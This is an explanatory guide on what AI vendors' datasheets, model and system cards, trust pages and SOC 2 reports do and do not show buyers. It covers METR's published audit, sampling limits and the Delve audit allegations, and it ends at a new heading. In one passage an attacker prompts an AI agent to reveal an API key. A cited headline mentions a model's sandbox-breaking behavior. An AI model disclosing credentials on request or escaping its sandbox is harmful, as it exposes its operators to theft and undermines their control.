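# What vendor datasheets, model cards and SOC 2 reports do and do not establish about an AI product

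## The documents AI vendors supply and the questions buyers need answered

In a third-party risk assessment, a buyer identifies the risks it takes on by using another organisation's product or service. Companies now assess AI products the way they already assessed payroll processors and cloud hosts, largely by reading what the vendor sends them. These documents follow conventions from accountancy, machine-learning research and sales writing, and in most cases nobody outside the vendor has checked them.

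Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about appointments, bills and how to prepare for a procedure. A small software company sells one that runs on a language model rented from a large AI developer, and it sends each patient's message to the developer's computers through a programming interface (API). When the hospital asks about risk, the company sends a two-page product datasheet, a SOC 2 report (an accountant's opinion on the company's security controls), a link to the AI developer's long report on the model, a completed security questionnaire and the address of a "trust page". All of these may be accurate, but the hospital still has to work out which document addresses which concern, and whether any of them describes the chatbot that patients will use.

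### Model, product and organisation

These documents can describe the model, the product or the organisation. The model is the set of trained weights that turns inputs into outputs. The product is what someone builds around the model, including filters, search tools, a user interface and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. The organisation is the company that runs the product, including its staff, computers and procedures. There are often two organisations, one that sells the product and another that hosts the model.

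Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, shows that two products can share one model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next release, 5.2, and an older model answers when Fable blocks a request in one of those fields, so a single product can also contain several models. A product's behavior also depends on its system prompt. Anthropic reported in the September card that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, the company's own chat site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. A firm that builds a chatbot on the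 API writes its own system prompt, so it may not get the same improvement.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM Research, makes the same distinction using the example of a speech translator. The customer sends in audio and gets back audio in another language, without seeing the separate models that recognise the speech, translate it and speak the result. The paper adds that safe components can make an unsafe system, and that engineers can sometimes build a safe system from unsafe components. A buyer therefore cannot infer from good documents about the parts that the whole is good.

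A SOC 2 examination generally covers the system that provides a service rather than the whole organisation, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). Accountants have a separate examination for a company's whole cybersecurity programme. Anthropic, on a help page about its credentials, lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II among those that apply to commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and refers readers elsewhere for the consumer versions of Claude.

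### The kinds of document

| Document | Who writes it | What it describes | Who checks it | Date to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product datasheet | The vendor, for buyers | The product | Usually nobody outside the vendor | Date of issue, if there is one |
| Dataset datasheet | The dataset's creators | One dataset | No outside check required | Version of the dataset |
| Model card | The model's developer | One model | No outside check required | Version and date of the model |
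| System card | The model's developer | A model release and its safeguards | The developer, with outsiders running some tests | Release date and later amendments |
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's management and an accountant | A system and its controls | The accountant | One date (Type I) or a period (Type II) |
| Trust page | The vendor | Certificates, policies, suppliers | Nobody, though it may link to audited documents | The day the buyer reads it |
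| Completed questionnaire | The vendor | The vendor's controls | Nobody, unless someone follows up | The day the vendor filled it in |

"Datasheet" has two meanings. In sales, it is a vendor's short statement of what a product does and how well it performs. In machine-learning research, it is a structured account of a dataset that covers how it was collected, what it contains and what it is suited for. A vendor that says it has a datasheet could mean either. Both uses come from electronics, where every component has a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. International standards also specify how manufacturers should test electronic components, whereas AI vendors mostly decide for themselves what to measure.

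A trust page is a website where a vendor gathers its security documents. Harvey, which sells AI software for legal work, addresses its page to current and prospective customers "conducting due diligence". The page offers certifications, control documents and a list of subprocessors, the outside firms that handle customers' data.

### Where the documents came from

Accountants' reports were the earliest of these documents. American auditors had a standard, SAS 70, for reporting on outside firms whose work affected a customer's financial statements. Customers kept asking for SAS 70 reports on matters unrelated to financial reporting, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011). The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) responded with three types of report. SOC 1 covered financial reporting, SOC 2 covered security, availability, processing integrity,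 confidentiality and privacy, and SOC 3 was a shorter version for the general public. Until then, vendors had often supplied lists of frequently asked questions or of their own controls. Nobody had defined what an adequate description contained, vendors did not judge their controls by consistent criteria, and there was no settled way to get an independent accountant's view on matters outside financial reporting. Much of the documentation that comes with AI products still has these problems.

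In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) wanted to make dataset creators think harder about their work and help users choose datasets better. Their questions include why the dataset exists, who paid for it, and whether the people in it gave consent. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and did not want the process automated. They also stated that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still advises against admitting any training dataset to a registry without a datasheet.

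In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the counterpart for models, a one- or two-page record with nine parts, including intended use, test data, results and caveats. They were mainly concerned that models can perform differently for different groups of people, since researchers had already found that commercial face-analysis systems failed far more often on darker-skinned women. In one worked example, a smile detector wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other groups, and the card included a warning against using the model to detect emotion. The proposal was intended partly for organisations deciding whether to adopt a model.

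Two pages can cover a smile detector because it has only one task. General-purpose language models can do many tasks, which is probably why developers moved to system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, defines system cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy AI systems. Anthropic's September 2026 card is more than 200 pages long.

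Of the early proposals, IBM's FactSheets came closest to describing what a buyer of a hosted service pays for, because they covered the finished service. Arnold and colleagues modelled them on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard and usually reports tests it ran itself. They knew that makers of children's products in the United States must use an approved laboratory, but they thought that compulsory outside checks, against requirements nobody had yet settled, might stifle a young industry. They also saw that suppliers could pick flattering metrics, so they proposed defining each metric precisely enough for customers to repeat the test. Customers can do this only if they have the necessary data, skill and access.

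The writing of these documents is becoming automated, against the wishes of Gebru and colleagues, so a tidy card is weak evidence that anyone thought about its contents. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 2,541 cases to measure how well language models write model cards and data cards. Community sites such as Hugging Face host more than two million models and datasets, too many for people to document by hand. Zhang and colleagues also warned that simpler automatic methods often invent details when they summarise long documents.

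### Claims, test results and opinions

A claim is a vendor's statement about itself or its product. A test result records what happened when someone ran a stated procedure. An independent opinion is a signed judgement by a qualified outsider who has examined evidence against stated criteria.

A Type II SOC 2 report contains all of these. Management describes the system and claims, in a written assertion, that the controls worked over the period. The accountant lists the tests and their results, then gives an overall opinion. Without the accountant's part, the rest can still look convincing. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes a client whose software supplier had sent a document it called its SOC 2. The document had a system description, a list of controls and management's assertion that the company met its criteria, but no auditor's opinion, because the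 supplier had put it together by itself.

Questionnaires can sit at different points on this scale. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released its current questionnaire for AI vendors, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1*, in June 2026. A vendor can publish its answers in the Alliance's registry as a self-assessment, with no outside audit. According to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, the vendor gets a badge if its answers pass an automated check, and a higher level requires certification. A buyer who sees only a logo on a trust page needs to find out which of these the vendor has.

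An accountant's opinion is stronger evidence than a vendor's own test only when both cover the same subject. A buyer cannot learn how often a chatbot gives wrong answers from an accountant's opinion on who can log in to a server. The vendor's own accuracy test is relevant to that question, even though the vendor has a conflict of interest.

### Six questions for any document

1. What object does it cover? The name on the cover may belong to a model, a product or a company. Anthropic notes throughout its system card whether it tested Fable or Mythos, and many documents are less careful. A supplier list can help. Willo, which sells video-interview software, names Anthropic and OpenAI among its suppliers, so a buyer learns whose models may be involved, though not which ones or for what.

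2. What exactly does the vendor assert? "Our tests found no failures" is a much smaller statement than "the system is reliable". OpenAI made the point about its own work in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

3. Who ran the tests? Often the answer changes from page to page. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card in-house and had outside evaluators run others. It also matters whether anyone else could run them. Simula's reviewers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, some of which depended on internal test software or on configurations that the public API does not offer.

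4. Against what standard? Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one small language model for stereotyped wording about four groups of people, and counted a rate above 5% as a warning. When they asked the model to continue a story, all four groups came out above the line. When they asked for a personnel memo, none did. An auditor who had picked just one kind of prompt could honestly have published either verdict. SOC 2 auditors at least work from published criteria. For most properties of a model, the choice of test still lies with whoever runs it.

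5. Which version, and which dates? Mitchell and colleagues compared the first and fifth versions of a classifier that scores comments for toxicity. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a card for one would mislead a user of the other. Outside tests have the same weakness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one, as the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, pointed out. Documents change as well: OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September and revised it six days later.

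6. What is missing? Some gaps are there by design. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a developer might keep its training data confidential and give only basic details, and Anthropic's September card describes the training data in a few paragraphs. In a SOC 2 engagement, management chooses which services and which categories the accountant examines. It may also "carve out" a supplier, leaving that supplier's controls outside the audit. If the supplier is the company that hosts the model, the buyer needs that company's own report, and has to ask the same questions of it.

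## What a SOC 2 report covers: METR's published report

METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its SOC 2 report online. Most companies show theirs only to customers and serious prospects, often under a confidentiality agreement. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* has 40 numbered pages and a fairly standard layout, so a buyer who reads it will know where to look in a vendor's report.

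METR tests AI developers' models and does not sell its own. In September 2026, for example, it published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Developers give METR access to their models, sometimes before release, so the readers with the most at stake in its SOC 2 report are probably the developers who trust it with secrets. An AI vendor's SOC 2 report would describe a different kind of system, but in the same form and with the same limits.

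### The four parts

The report opens with the auditor's opinion, which Insight Assurance, an accounting firm in Tampa, Florida, signed on 16 December 2025. The Type I opinion covers only the security category on a single day, 1 August 2025. The firm concluded that METR had fairly described the system it had designed and put in place by that day, and that the controls, as designed, gave reasonable assurance that METR would keep its security commitments. The second conclusion depends on two conditions that Insight Assurance did not test: that METR's staff operated the controls properly, and that Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts the system, met its own responsibilities.

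One of METR's controls is a quarterly review of who has access to the platform. A Type I examination can establish that METR has this procedure and that it makes sense, but not that anyone carried out the review in the spring. METR called the result a "certification" in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), as many companies do, but it is an accountant's opinion, which is a judgement with conditions and has no pass mark.

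Insight Assurance also restricted the report's intended users, although anyone can now read it. The intended users include METR, users of the platform, business partners and regulators, provided they understand the service, the criteria and the limits of internal controls.

In the one-page management's assertion, METR states, in nearly the same words as the auditor, that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. The purpose is to put in writing that METR is responsible for the description it wrote, the criteria it selected and the controls it named.

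The system description fills the next 13 pages. The platform, called Inspect Action, runs tests on AI models automatically, stores the results and displays them to staff. The UK AI Security Institute developed the software, and METR operates it for internal use only. METR's main security commitments include restricting access, detecting intrusions, encrypting data and following set procedures after an incident. The description also gives some figures that a partner could compare with its own rules. METR removes a departing employee's access and installs critical security patches within three days, and it installs other patches within seven. Its most sensitive class of data covers what outside partners share, including the existence of an unreleased model.

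A description like this goes out of date quickly. METR reports that, since the examination date, Inspect Action had replaced an older system, Vivaria, as its main internal service. Anyone who reads the report in December 2026 is reading about controls as they stood 16 months earlier.

The last part lists the 33 security criteria and the controls METR says it uses to meet each one. These include background checks on staff, encryption of stored customer data, and a requirement that someone other than the author approve each software change. The list looks longer than it is because it repeats controls under different criteria. Continuous scanning for known weaknesses appears under eight of them.

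None of these controls tests whether METR's evaluation scores are right. If a fault in the scoring software marked failed tasks as passed, METR's rule that staff must test and review every change might catch it. The access controls also make it harder for an outsider to alter a result. But no control requires anyone to repeat an evaluation, compare a score with a known answer or check whether the tasks measure what METR thinks they measure. The report gives some useful evidence to a developer worried about leaks, but a reader who doubts a score has to study METR's published methods.

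### What the boundary leaves out

METR defined the audited system as the servers that run evaluations, the databases, the proxy through which staff access outside models, and the tools for releasing new software. It excluded developers' sandboxes (separate environments for trying things out), all accounts not used in production, and anything that supports the service only indirectly.

METR's report carves out AWS, a subservice organisation, so Insight Assurance did not examine AWS's controls. The report lists two controls that AWS must provide, which are guarding the data centres and destroying old hardware. METR lists no control of its own for physical access to its production systems and assigns that criterion to AWS. METR reviews AWS's own SOC 2 report every year, and a reader who cares about the data centres would have to do the same.

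METR lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as software, alongside Slack and a password manager, and gives their purposes as "AI tool" and "AI model and dataset access". It does not list them as subservice organisations, so it states no controls that it relies on them to operate, and a reader has none to follow up. That may be reasonable, because a supplier counts as a subservice organisation only if METR needs the supplier's controls to keep its own commitments, and an evaluator mostly uses models as the things it tests.

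Leaving the model host off the list of subservice organisations would be much harder to defend for the company selling a hospital chatbot, which sends every patient's message to an outside host. Ben Burkett, a partner at Linford & Co, has seen organisations list their cloud provider and payment processor but miss the AI model provider that runs their core analytics. A buyer can check for this in a few minutes by searching the system description for the model host's name.

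Two incidents at METR in 2026 show why the boundary matters. In the first, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to METR's account for public models (METR, 2026). A flaw in the researcher's app silently switched off the login check. In March an attacker found the server, prompted an agent to reveal the key and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information. A personal server seems to fall outside the audited platform, so the theft is evidence that an organisation can suffer a large loss outside the system its auditor examined, not that an audited control failed. METR later tightened its rules on putting its credentials on machines it does not own.

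In May, while attackers were probing its public systems, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool through its public viewer for test transcripts. A bug in the tool could have given access to unpublished data, including some from sensitive models that should not have been in that database. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. It is less clear whether this incident involved the audited system, because the audited platform included a web viewer but METR does not say it was the public one. In any case, a Type I opinion for 1 August 2025 does not cover March or May 2026.

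### What a Type II report adds

For a Type II report, the auditor tests whether people and machines operated the controls over a period. Insight Assurance wrote one for Fragment, a company that sells ledger software to financial businesses. Fragment has nothing to do with AI, but its report has almost the same layout as METR's, so the differences are easy to see. Fragment's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) adds two columns to the list of controls, one for the auditor's tests and one for the results. The auditor could question staff, watch a control in operation, inspect records or perform the control again.

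The period ran for only three months, from 10 February to 10 May 2025. Automation Consultants' *A Type 2 Independent Services Auditor's Report on Controls Relevant to Security* (2025) covers six months, and minware's *SOC 2 Type II Report* (2025) covers twelve. The length matters because many controls operate once a year. Fragment had done its annual risk assessment, its review of critical suppliers and its staff security training in January, just before the period opened. It also hired nobody during the three months, so there were no background checks or new confidentiality agreements to examine. Insight Assurance disclosed that it had not tested these controls, but still gave an unmodified opinion.

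That gap matters especially to a buyer of an AI product, because the supplier review is where a vendor would be expected to look into its model host. In Fragment's case, the auditor confirmed that a policy and a list of suppliers existed but did not test any review.

The column of tests matters as much as the column of results. One of Fragment's controls was to patch its servers regularly. The auditor tested this by inspecting a security policy and a configuration standard, and recorded "No exceptions noted". Another control was to keep a disaster recovery plan and test it every year, but the auditor's listed test was to confirm that there was a plan. These results are accurate for what was tested, but a policy that requires patching is weak evidence that anybody patched a server.

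When a test finds a failure, the auditor records an exception. Suppose a vendor promises to remove departing employees' access within three days, and the auditor finds that 3 of 20 kept theirs for a month. The report would list the exception, often with a response from management. The overall opinion could still be clean if other controls made up for the lapse. If the failure is serious enough that the vendor did not meet a criterion, the auditor qualifies the opinion, which means approving everything except the named failure. An adverse opinion means the problems run through the whole system. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence gives no opinion. A buyer therefore needs to read the exceptions even in a clean report, and may be able to accept a qualified report if the failure doesn't affect their use of the product.

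The auditor's conclusion can also depend on what customers do. METR needed no customer-side controls, presumably because only its own staff operate the platform. Fragment listed four: its customers must manage their own users' access, report problems, meet their contractual obligations and tell Fragment when their administrative contacts change. In forming its opinion, the auditor assumed without checking that customers did these things.

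For a model reached through an API, guarding the key would be an obvious item on such a list. In the March theft, METR was the customer. The developer could have operated all its own controls correctly and still served the thief, because the thief held a valid key.

Vendors cover the months after the audit period ends with a gap letter, also called a bridge letter, in which management states whether its controls have changed materially since the last audit. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a checklist for buyers of AI products, includes a gap letter in its request for the latest Type II report. No auditor examines the letter, so it is only the vendor's claim. It can reasonably cover a few weeks or months until the next report, but it can't replace a report that never came. Automation Consultants' report reproduces a condition for using the accountants' SOC logo, which a company may display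 for only twelve months after the report's date.

### What a sample can miss

Fragment's auditor checked "a sample of changes" to see whether someone had approved each one, and found no exceptions. The report does not give the size of the sample, so readers can't judge how strong this evidence is.

Suppose that 5% of a vendor's software changes skip approval, and the auditor picks 25 changes at random. Each pick has a 95% chance of being a properly approved change. The chance that all 25 are is

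0.95^25 ≈ 0.28

If 5% of changes skip approval, an auditor who samples 25 changes will find no failures more than a quarter of the time. The chance of finding none is 78% if 1% of changes skip approval, and about 7% if 10% do. A sample of 25 is therefore decent for detecting a control that has broken down, but poor for detecting one that people occasionally ignore. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure at the 5% rate, the auditor would need to sample 59 changes.

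The calculation assumes a very large pool of changes. If the vendor made only 100 changes in the period and 5 skipped approval, the chance of missing all 5 falls only slightly, to about 23%.

Random selection is the more doubtful assumption. An engineer who pushes an urgent fix may never open a ticket, and an auditor who samples from the tickets cannot select that change, however large the sample. The calculation also holds only if the auditor did the work described in the report, and the 2026 allegations involving the compliance start-up Delve made that harder to assume.

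Auditors can also gather evidence without sampling. Some vendors set up their software so that nobody can release a change without a second person's approval. An auditor can learn more by checking that setting and who can override it than by sampling 25 tickets. A buyer who sees "sample" in the tests column can ask how many items the auditor picked, from what list, and whether the system blocks unapproved changes or the vendor merely forbids them.

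For an AI product, the share of changes that were unapproved may matter less than what each change does, because one edit to a system prompt can alter every answer the product gives.

### Five claims about a hosted model

The criteria are public. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) contains a set of common criteria, whose codes begin with CC. A security examination needs only these. Each of the other four categories adds its own criteria. The AICPA revised the accompanying guidance in 2022 but did not change the criteria, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria and SOC 2* (2022).

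Many criteria end with "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are mainly the vendor's commitments to its customers, which it may make in contracts, service agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. A buyer therefore has to find a criterion that could cover a claim, then check that the vendor made a matching commitment and listed a control for it.

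| What the buyer wants supported | Criteria that could reach it | Category needed | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts are protected | CC6.1, CC6.6, CC6.7; also C1.1 | Security; confidentiality adds to it | Access rights, encryption, network defences |
| Prompts are not used for training | C1.1 and C1.2; P4.1 for personal information | Confidentiality or privacy | Controls that keep customers' data out of training sets, if the vendor lists any |
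| Changes are approved | CC8.1 | Security | Approval records, release settings |
| Outputs are accurate | PI1.1 to PI1.5 | Processing integrity | Controls that hold output to the vendor's own specification |
| Harmful requests are refused | None by name; PI1.3 and PI1.4 if the specification includes it | Processing integrity | Whether filters and monitoring ran as described |

SOC 2 reports are most useful for assessing how a vendor protects prompts. The security criteria cover who can access stored information, how a company defends its network and how it protects data in transit, and auditors have long experience of testing these things. But if the vendor sends prompts to a model host that it carved out of the audit's scope, its report covers them only until they reach that host.

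The promise not to train on prompts fits the SOC 2 criteria less well. Criterion P4.1 limits the use of personal information to the purposes the company has stated, which is close to what a buyer wants. But it applies only to personal information, and a prompt may contain source code or a draft contract without any personal details. The confidentiality category also covers trade secrets, and the AICPA defines confidential information as information whose holder must limit its use, among other things. But the category's two additional criteria are about identifying, keeping and destroying such information. Under guidance added in 2022, as the accounting firm Baker Tilly summarises it, a company should keep confidential data no longer than the data's purpose requires. Quick deletion makes training on a prompt less likely but doesn't rule it out.

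Settling whether a vendor trains on customers' data would take a stated commitment not to do so, a control that enforces it (such as a block between the store of customer prompts and the training system) and a test of that control. A buyer should look for all three, because vendors often mention the audit and the promise together. For example, Anthropic's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, written for a Texas government programme that certifies cloud services, states in a single sentence that Anthropic hosts Claude for Enterprise in a production environment assessed under SOC 2 Type II and does not train models on customer data. Both statements may well be true, but a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether the auditor tested the part about training.

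Every security examination includes criterion CC8.1, which covers the approval of changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. New model weights or an edited system prompt would seem to fall within it, but whether the auditor looked at any such changes depends on whether the vendor's own procedures treat them as changes. A vendor that uses another company's model may not know when that model changes. Linford & Co warns that a provider can retrain or withdraw a model without any change process that its customers can see. Approval also doesn't establish that a change improved the product, since a manager can properly approve an update that makes the answers worse.

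The AICPA defines the processing integrity category as processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized". The detailed criteria require output to be accurate "in accordance with specifications", which the vendor writes. This suits a payroll system, where every input has a correct result and the specification defines how to compute it. But if a chatbot's specification is that it returns the model's reply to the right user within ten seconds, a false reply meets the specification as long as it reaches that user in time.

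One passage of the AICPA's guidance comes nearer to what a model card contains. Under PI1.1, the AICPA suggests that a company supplying data as part of its service define the data's source, accuracy and margin of uncertainty. A vendor could apply this to a model's answers and state an error rate. But this guidance is made up of what the AICPA calls points of focus, and a vendor does not have to address every one.

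No criterion mentions refusing harmful requests. A vendor could write refusals into its specification, or describe its filters as security controls where the harm is an attack on the system. The auditor could then check that the filter was running, that staff reviewed flagged conversations, and that someone approved changes to the filter's rules. These checks would be useful, but they would not give the buyer a refusal rate or show how the product handles a harmful request worded in an unfamiliar way.

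### The accounting firms' case, and what vendors choose

Some accounting firms think SOC 2 reports could cover more than they currently do. Baker Tilly argues that a company can include AI controls under the existing criteria, especially those for processing integrity. For example, the company could use only approved training data, test each model for accuracy, bias and error rates before release, record every retraining and version, log output errors, and monitor for drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change). An auditor could test each of these like any other control. Without judging the model's reasoning, the auditor could check whether the vendor ran its accuracy test before release, what threshold it had set, and whether it held the model back after a failure.

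Linford & Co makes a similar case for companies that use a vendor's models, arguing that the criteria don't need to change, only to be applied with AI in mind. Burkett concedes that nobody can fully audit the model itself. Auditors also don't evaluate AI vendors directly, and the vendors are usually carved out of the audit. He proposes auditing the controls around the model. A company can keep an inventory of its AI suppliers, work out what would break if one became unavailable, practice using a fallback, watch for changes to the supplier's models, and set alert thresholds for odd results. The auditor would then ask to see a deviation, the alert it triggered and how staff responded.

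This case is sound as an account of what the criteria permit. A vendor that ran all these controls, and had an auditor test them for a year, would give its customers better evidence than most AI buyers get now. The trouble is that nothing obliges a vendor to do it. Besides choosing the categories, management makes the commitments and names the controls. Baker Tilly itself acknowledges that SOC 2 sets outcomes without prescribing how to reach them, and that the AICPA has not formally brought AI frameworks into it. (Proposed new criteria may alter this.)

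Two vendors could sell chatbots built on the same model, both with processing integrity in scope. One might commit to having its answers agree with the customer's own documents in at least 95% of a monthly test set, and the other to processing each request as the user submitted it. Both could receive a clean opinion, and a buyer who compared only the covers would think the reports were equivalent.

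Once a category is in scope, all its criteria usually apply, except any that are irrelevant to the service. The auditor also judges the vendor's description, which cannot be too vague. EY says that under the 2022 guidance, a company should describe its principal commitments in enough detail to give readers a reasonable understanding of them, and that pointing to a document published elsewhere is often not enough. The list of commitments is therefore the most useful page for a buyer with a question about model behaviour. If the list does not mention accuracy or refusals, the auditor had no commitment on those subjects to test against.

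According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its latest SOC 2 Type II report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, the year immediately after the six months covered by the previous report. OpenAI chose to include security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity, the category with the criteria on accurate output. So the report could support claims about protecting prompts and approving changes, and it might support a promise about training if OpenAI listed suitable commitments and controls, but it would not show that ChatGPT's answers are correct. The AICPA states that the availability category sets no minimum level of performance, so a customer who needs a certain uptime has to get it into the contract.

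The products in scope matter as much as the categories. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists eight enterprise products against SOC 2 Type II and two international standards. Six of them, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding assistant Codex, are in scope for all three, while ChatGPT Business and Presence, a platform for customer-service agents, are in scope for only two. The free version of ChatGPT is not on the list, so an employee who pastes a contract into a free personal account gets no benefit from the company's audited product. Customers can read the SOC 2 report after logging in to the portal.

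Anthropic publishes less about its SOC 2 reports. Its help page does not list the categories they cover, but links to a portal for requesting copies. A buyer who wants to know whether processing integrity is in scope has to request the report and read the auditor's opening paragraph.

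## When the audit itself is in doubt: the Delve allegations of 2026

Buyers give a SOC 2 report more weight than a questionnaire because an independent accountant has signed it. In March 2026 an anonymous group of customers of Delve, a compliance company, alleged that for hundreds of businesses this signature gave almost no assurance. Delve denies this, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

Delve sells audit preparation software. Customers store policies and collect evidence in it, and their auditors log in to review that evidence. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded the company in 2023 after dropping out of MIT, and it quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

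### The leak and the accusation

The dispute began in late December 2025 with an anonymous email to hundreds of Delve's customers. The sender said Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to the customers' audit reports open to the public and was writing the reports itself. Kaushik, the chief executive, told customers that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, which linked to draft reports. He said the claims about the audits were false and the customers' reports were valid.

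People at several of these customers then compared notes, and one of them published the results under a pseudonym. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, gave customers invented evidence, and sent them to audit firms that signed without checking.

Some of this is DeepDelver's first-hand testimony. By that account, Delve first asked $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added certification to ISO 27001 (an international security standard) and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. The customer's trust page showed a full set of security measures before anyone had done any work. The platform supplied pre-written minutes for a board meeting, and DeepDelver's company adopted them although the meeting never took place. The penetration test was never done, because Delve told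 the company that an automated scan was enough.

Delve's questionnaire tool answered about 70% of prospective buyers' questions. It drew on the adopted policies, so its answers included a penetration test and backup drills that nobody had carried out. A buyer who compared the SOC 2 report, the trust page and the questionnaire would have found them consistent, because all three came largely from the same templates. DeepDelver recalls that many buyers never opened the report. Others asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals while it struggled to answer.

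DeepDelver admits that the company kept quiet about the false answers. The admission is embarrassing, which makes it easier to believe, but it also gives the author a reason to shift blame onto Delve.

### What the leaked files had in common

The leak contained 575 text files. DeepDelver set aside 81 ISO 27001 forms and counted the other 494 as SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type II. DeepDelver then searched them for particular phrases.

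| Text found | Files | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about security software on staff devices | 493 of 494 | Management |
| An ungrammatical sentence about security policies | 492 of 494 | Management |
| No security incidents occurred, so the auditor could not test the response to them (with a verb missing) | 259 of 259 | Auditor |
| No significant changes in key staff, so nothing to test | 259 of 259 | Auditor |
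| No customers left, so the auditor could not test data deletion | 259 of 259 | Auditor |
| Cyber insurance "could not be tested" because no incidents occurred | 259 of 259 | Auditor |

Of the 494 files, 493 share a sentence, but that doesn't show how much of the whole text matches. The shared sentence is also from the system description, which management often prepares with help from a consultant or a platform. Boilerplate there suggests that the vendor was careless, or dishonest if the software described doesn't exist, but it is weak evidence about the auditor.

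The last four rows are more serious, because an auditor should write that text after testing. One such conclusion in one report is ordinary, as with Fragment's untested background checks. But suppose that each of 259 companies had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers for the period. The chance that every one of them did is

0.99^259 ≈ 0.07

At 90% each, the probability is about one in 700 billion. No calculation is needed for the insurance row, because an auditor can test whether a company has insurance by asking to see the policy, even if there has been no incident.

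The weak point in the analysis is that the files were drafts. Some customers had not yet filled in their descriptions, and some entries were evidently trials, with text such as "sdf" in place of a company name, so the 494 files probably represent fewer than 494 customers. In principle, an auditor could later correct a draft that already had its results filled in, but DeepDelver says nobody did. The final reports for two customers, Ziina and Cluely, had the same text as the drafts apart from the signature, and DeepDelver claims that the rest match too. Much of the case depends on this comparison, which anyone with a draft and the matching final report can repeat.

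DeepDelver also found a draft with one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the opinion. But not every audit fitted the pattern. DeepDelver thought Prescient Assurance, which audited the AI app-building company Lovable, had written its own tests and conclusions. The description of Lovable's system still contained template claims, some of which Prescient had not tested.

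### Delve's answers

In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve said that it does not issue reports. By its account, it shows auditors the evidence and provides a draft for the customer to edit, then licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final version. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve attributed the shared wording to standard sets of controls, which it said most compliance platforms use, and to templates from the auditors. It said the board minutes were a starting point for customers to review and change.

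Delve's response is partly reasonable. Standard controls lead to similar tests, and the METR and Fragment reports also look alike, which is no reason to infer fraud. But standardisation explains identical tests much better than it explains identical results, and the response does not explain how 259 companies came to have the same findings about departing customers and insurance.

Delve then repeated its denial and offered customers a free repeat audit by a peer-reviewed firm, a free penetration test and direct contact with their auditors. By early April, Kaushik had apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that Delve had scaled quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had halted any automation that touched the auditors' work. He also said that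 an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, taken internal data and used it in a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with selective screenshots.

Theft of the data would matter to the police and to a judgement of DeepDelver's motives, but it would have little bearing on whether the drafts are genuine, and Kaushik himself described the spreadsheet as Delve's own. Both sides therefore accept that Delve provided draft reports and pre-written board minutes, and that a spreadsheet linking to the drafts got out. They disagree about whether the auditors tested anything before they signed. Delve's changes are consistent with the accusation, but also with an honest company trying to keep frightened customers.

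The Tech reported that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, dropped the company from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public ruling on the allegations and no confirmed criminal charge or regulatory action against Delve. DeepDelver's claims about the audit firms, including that two of them worked from India while using American mailing addresses, are also unproven.

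### LiteLLM, Mercor and what a breach can show

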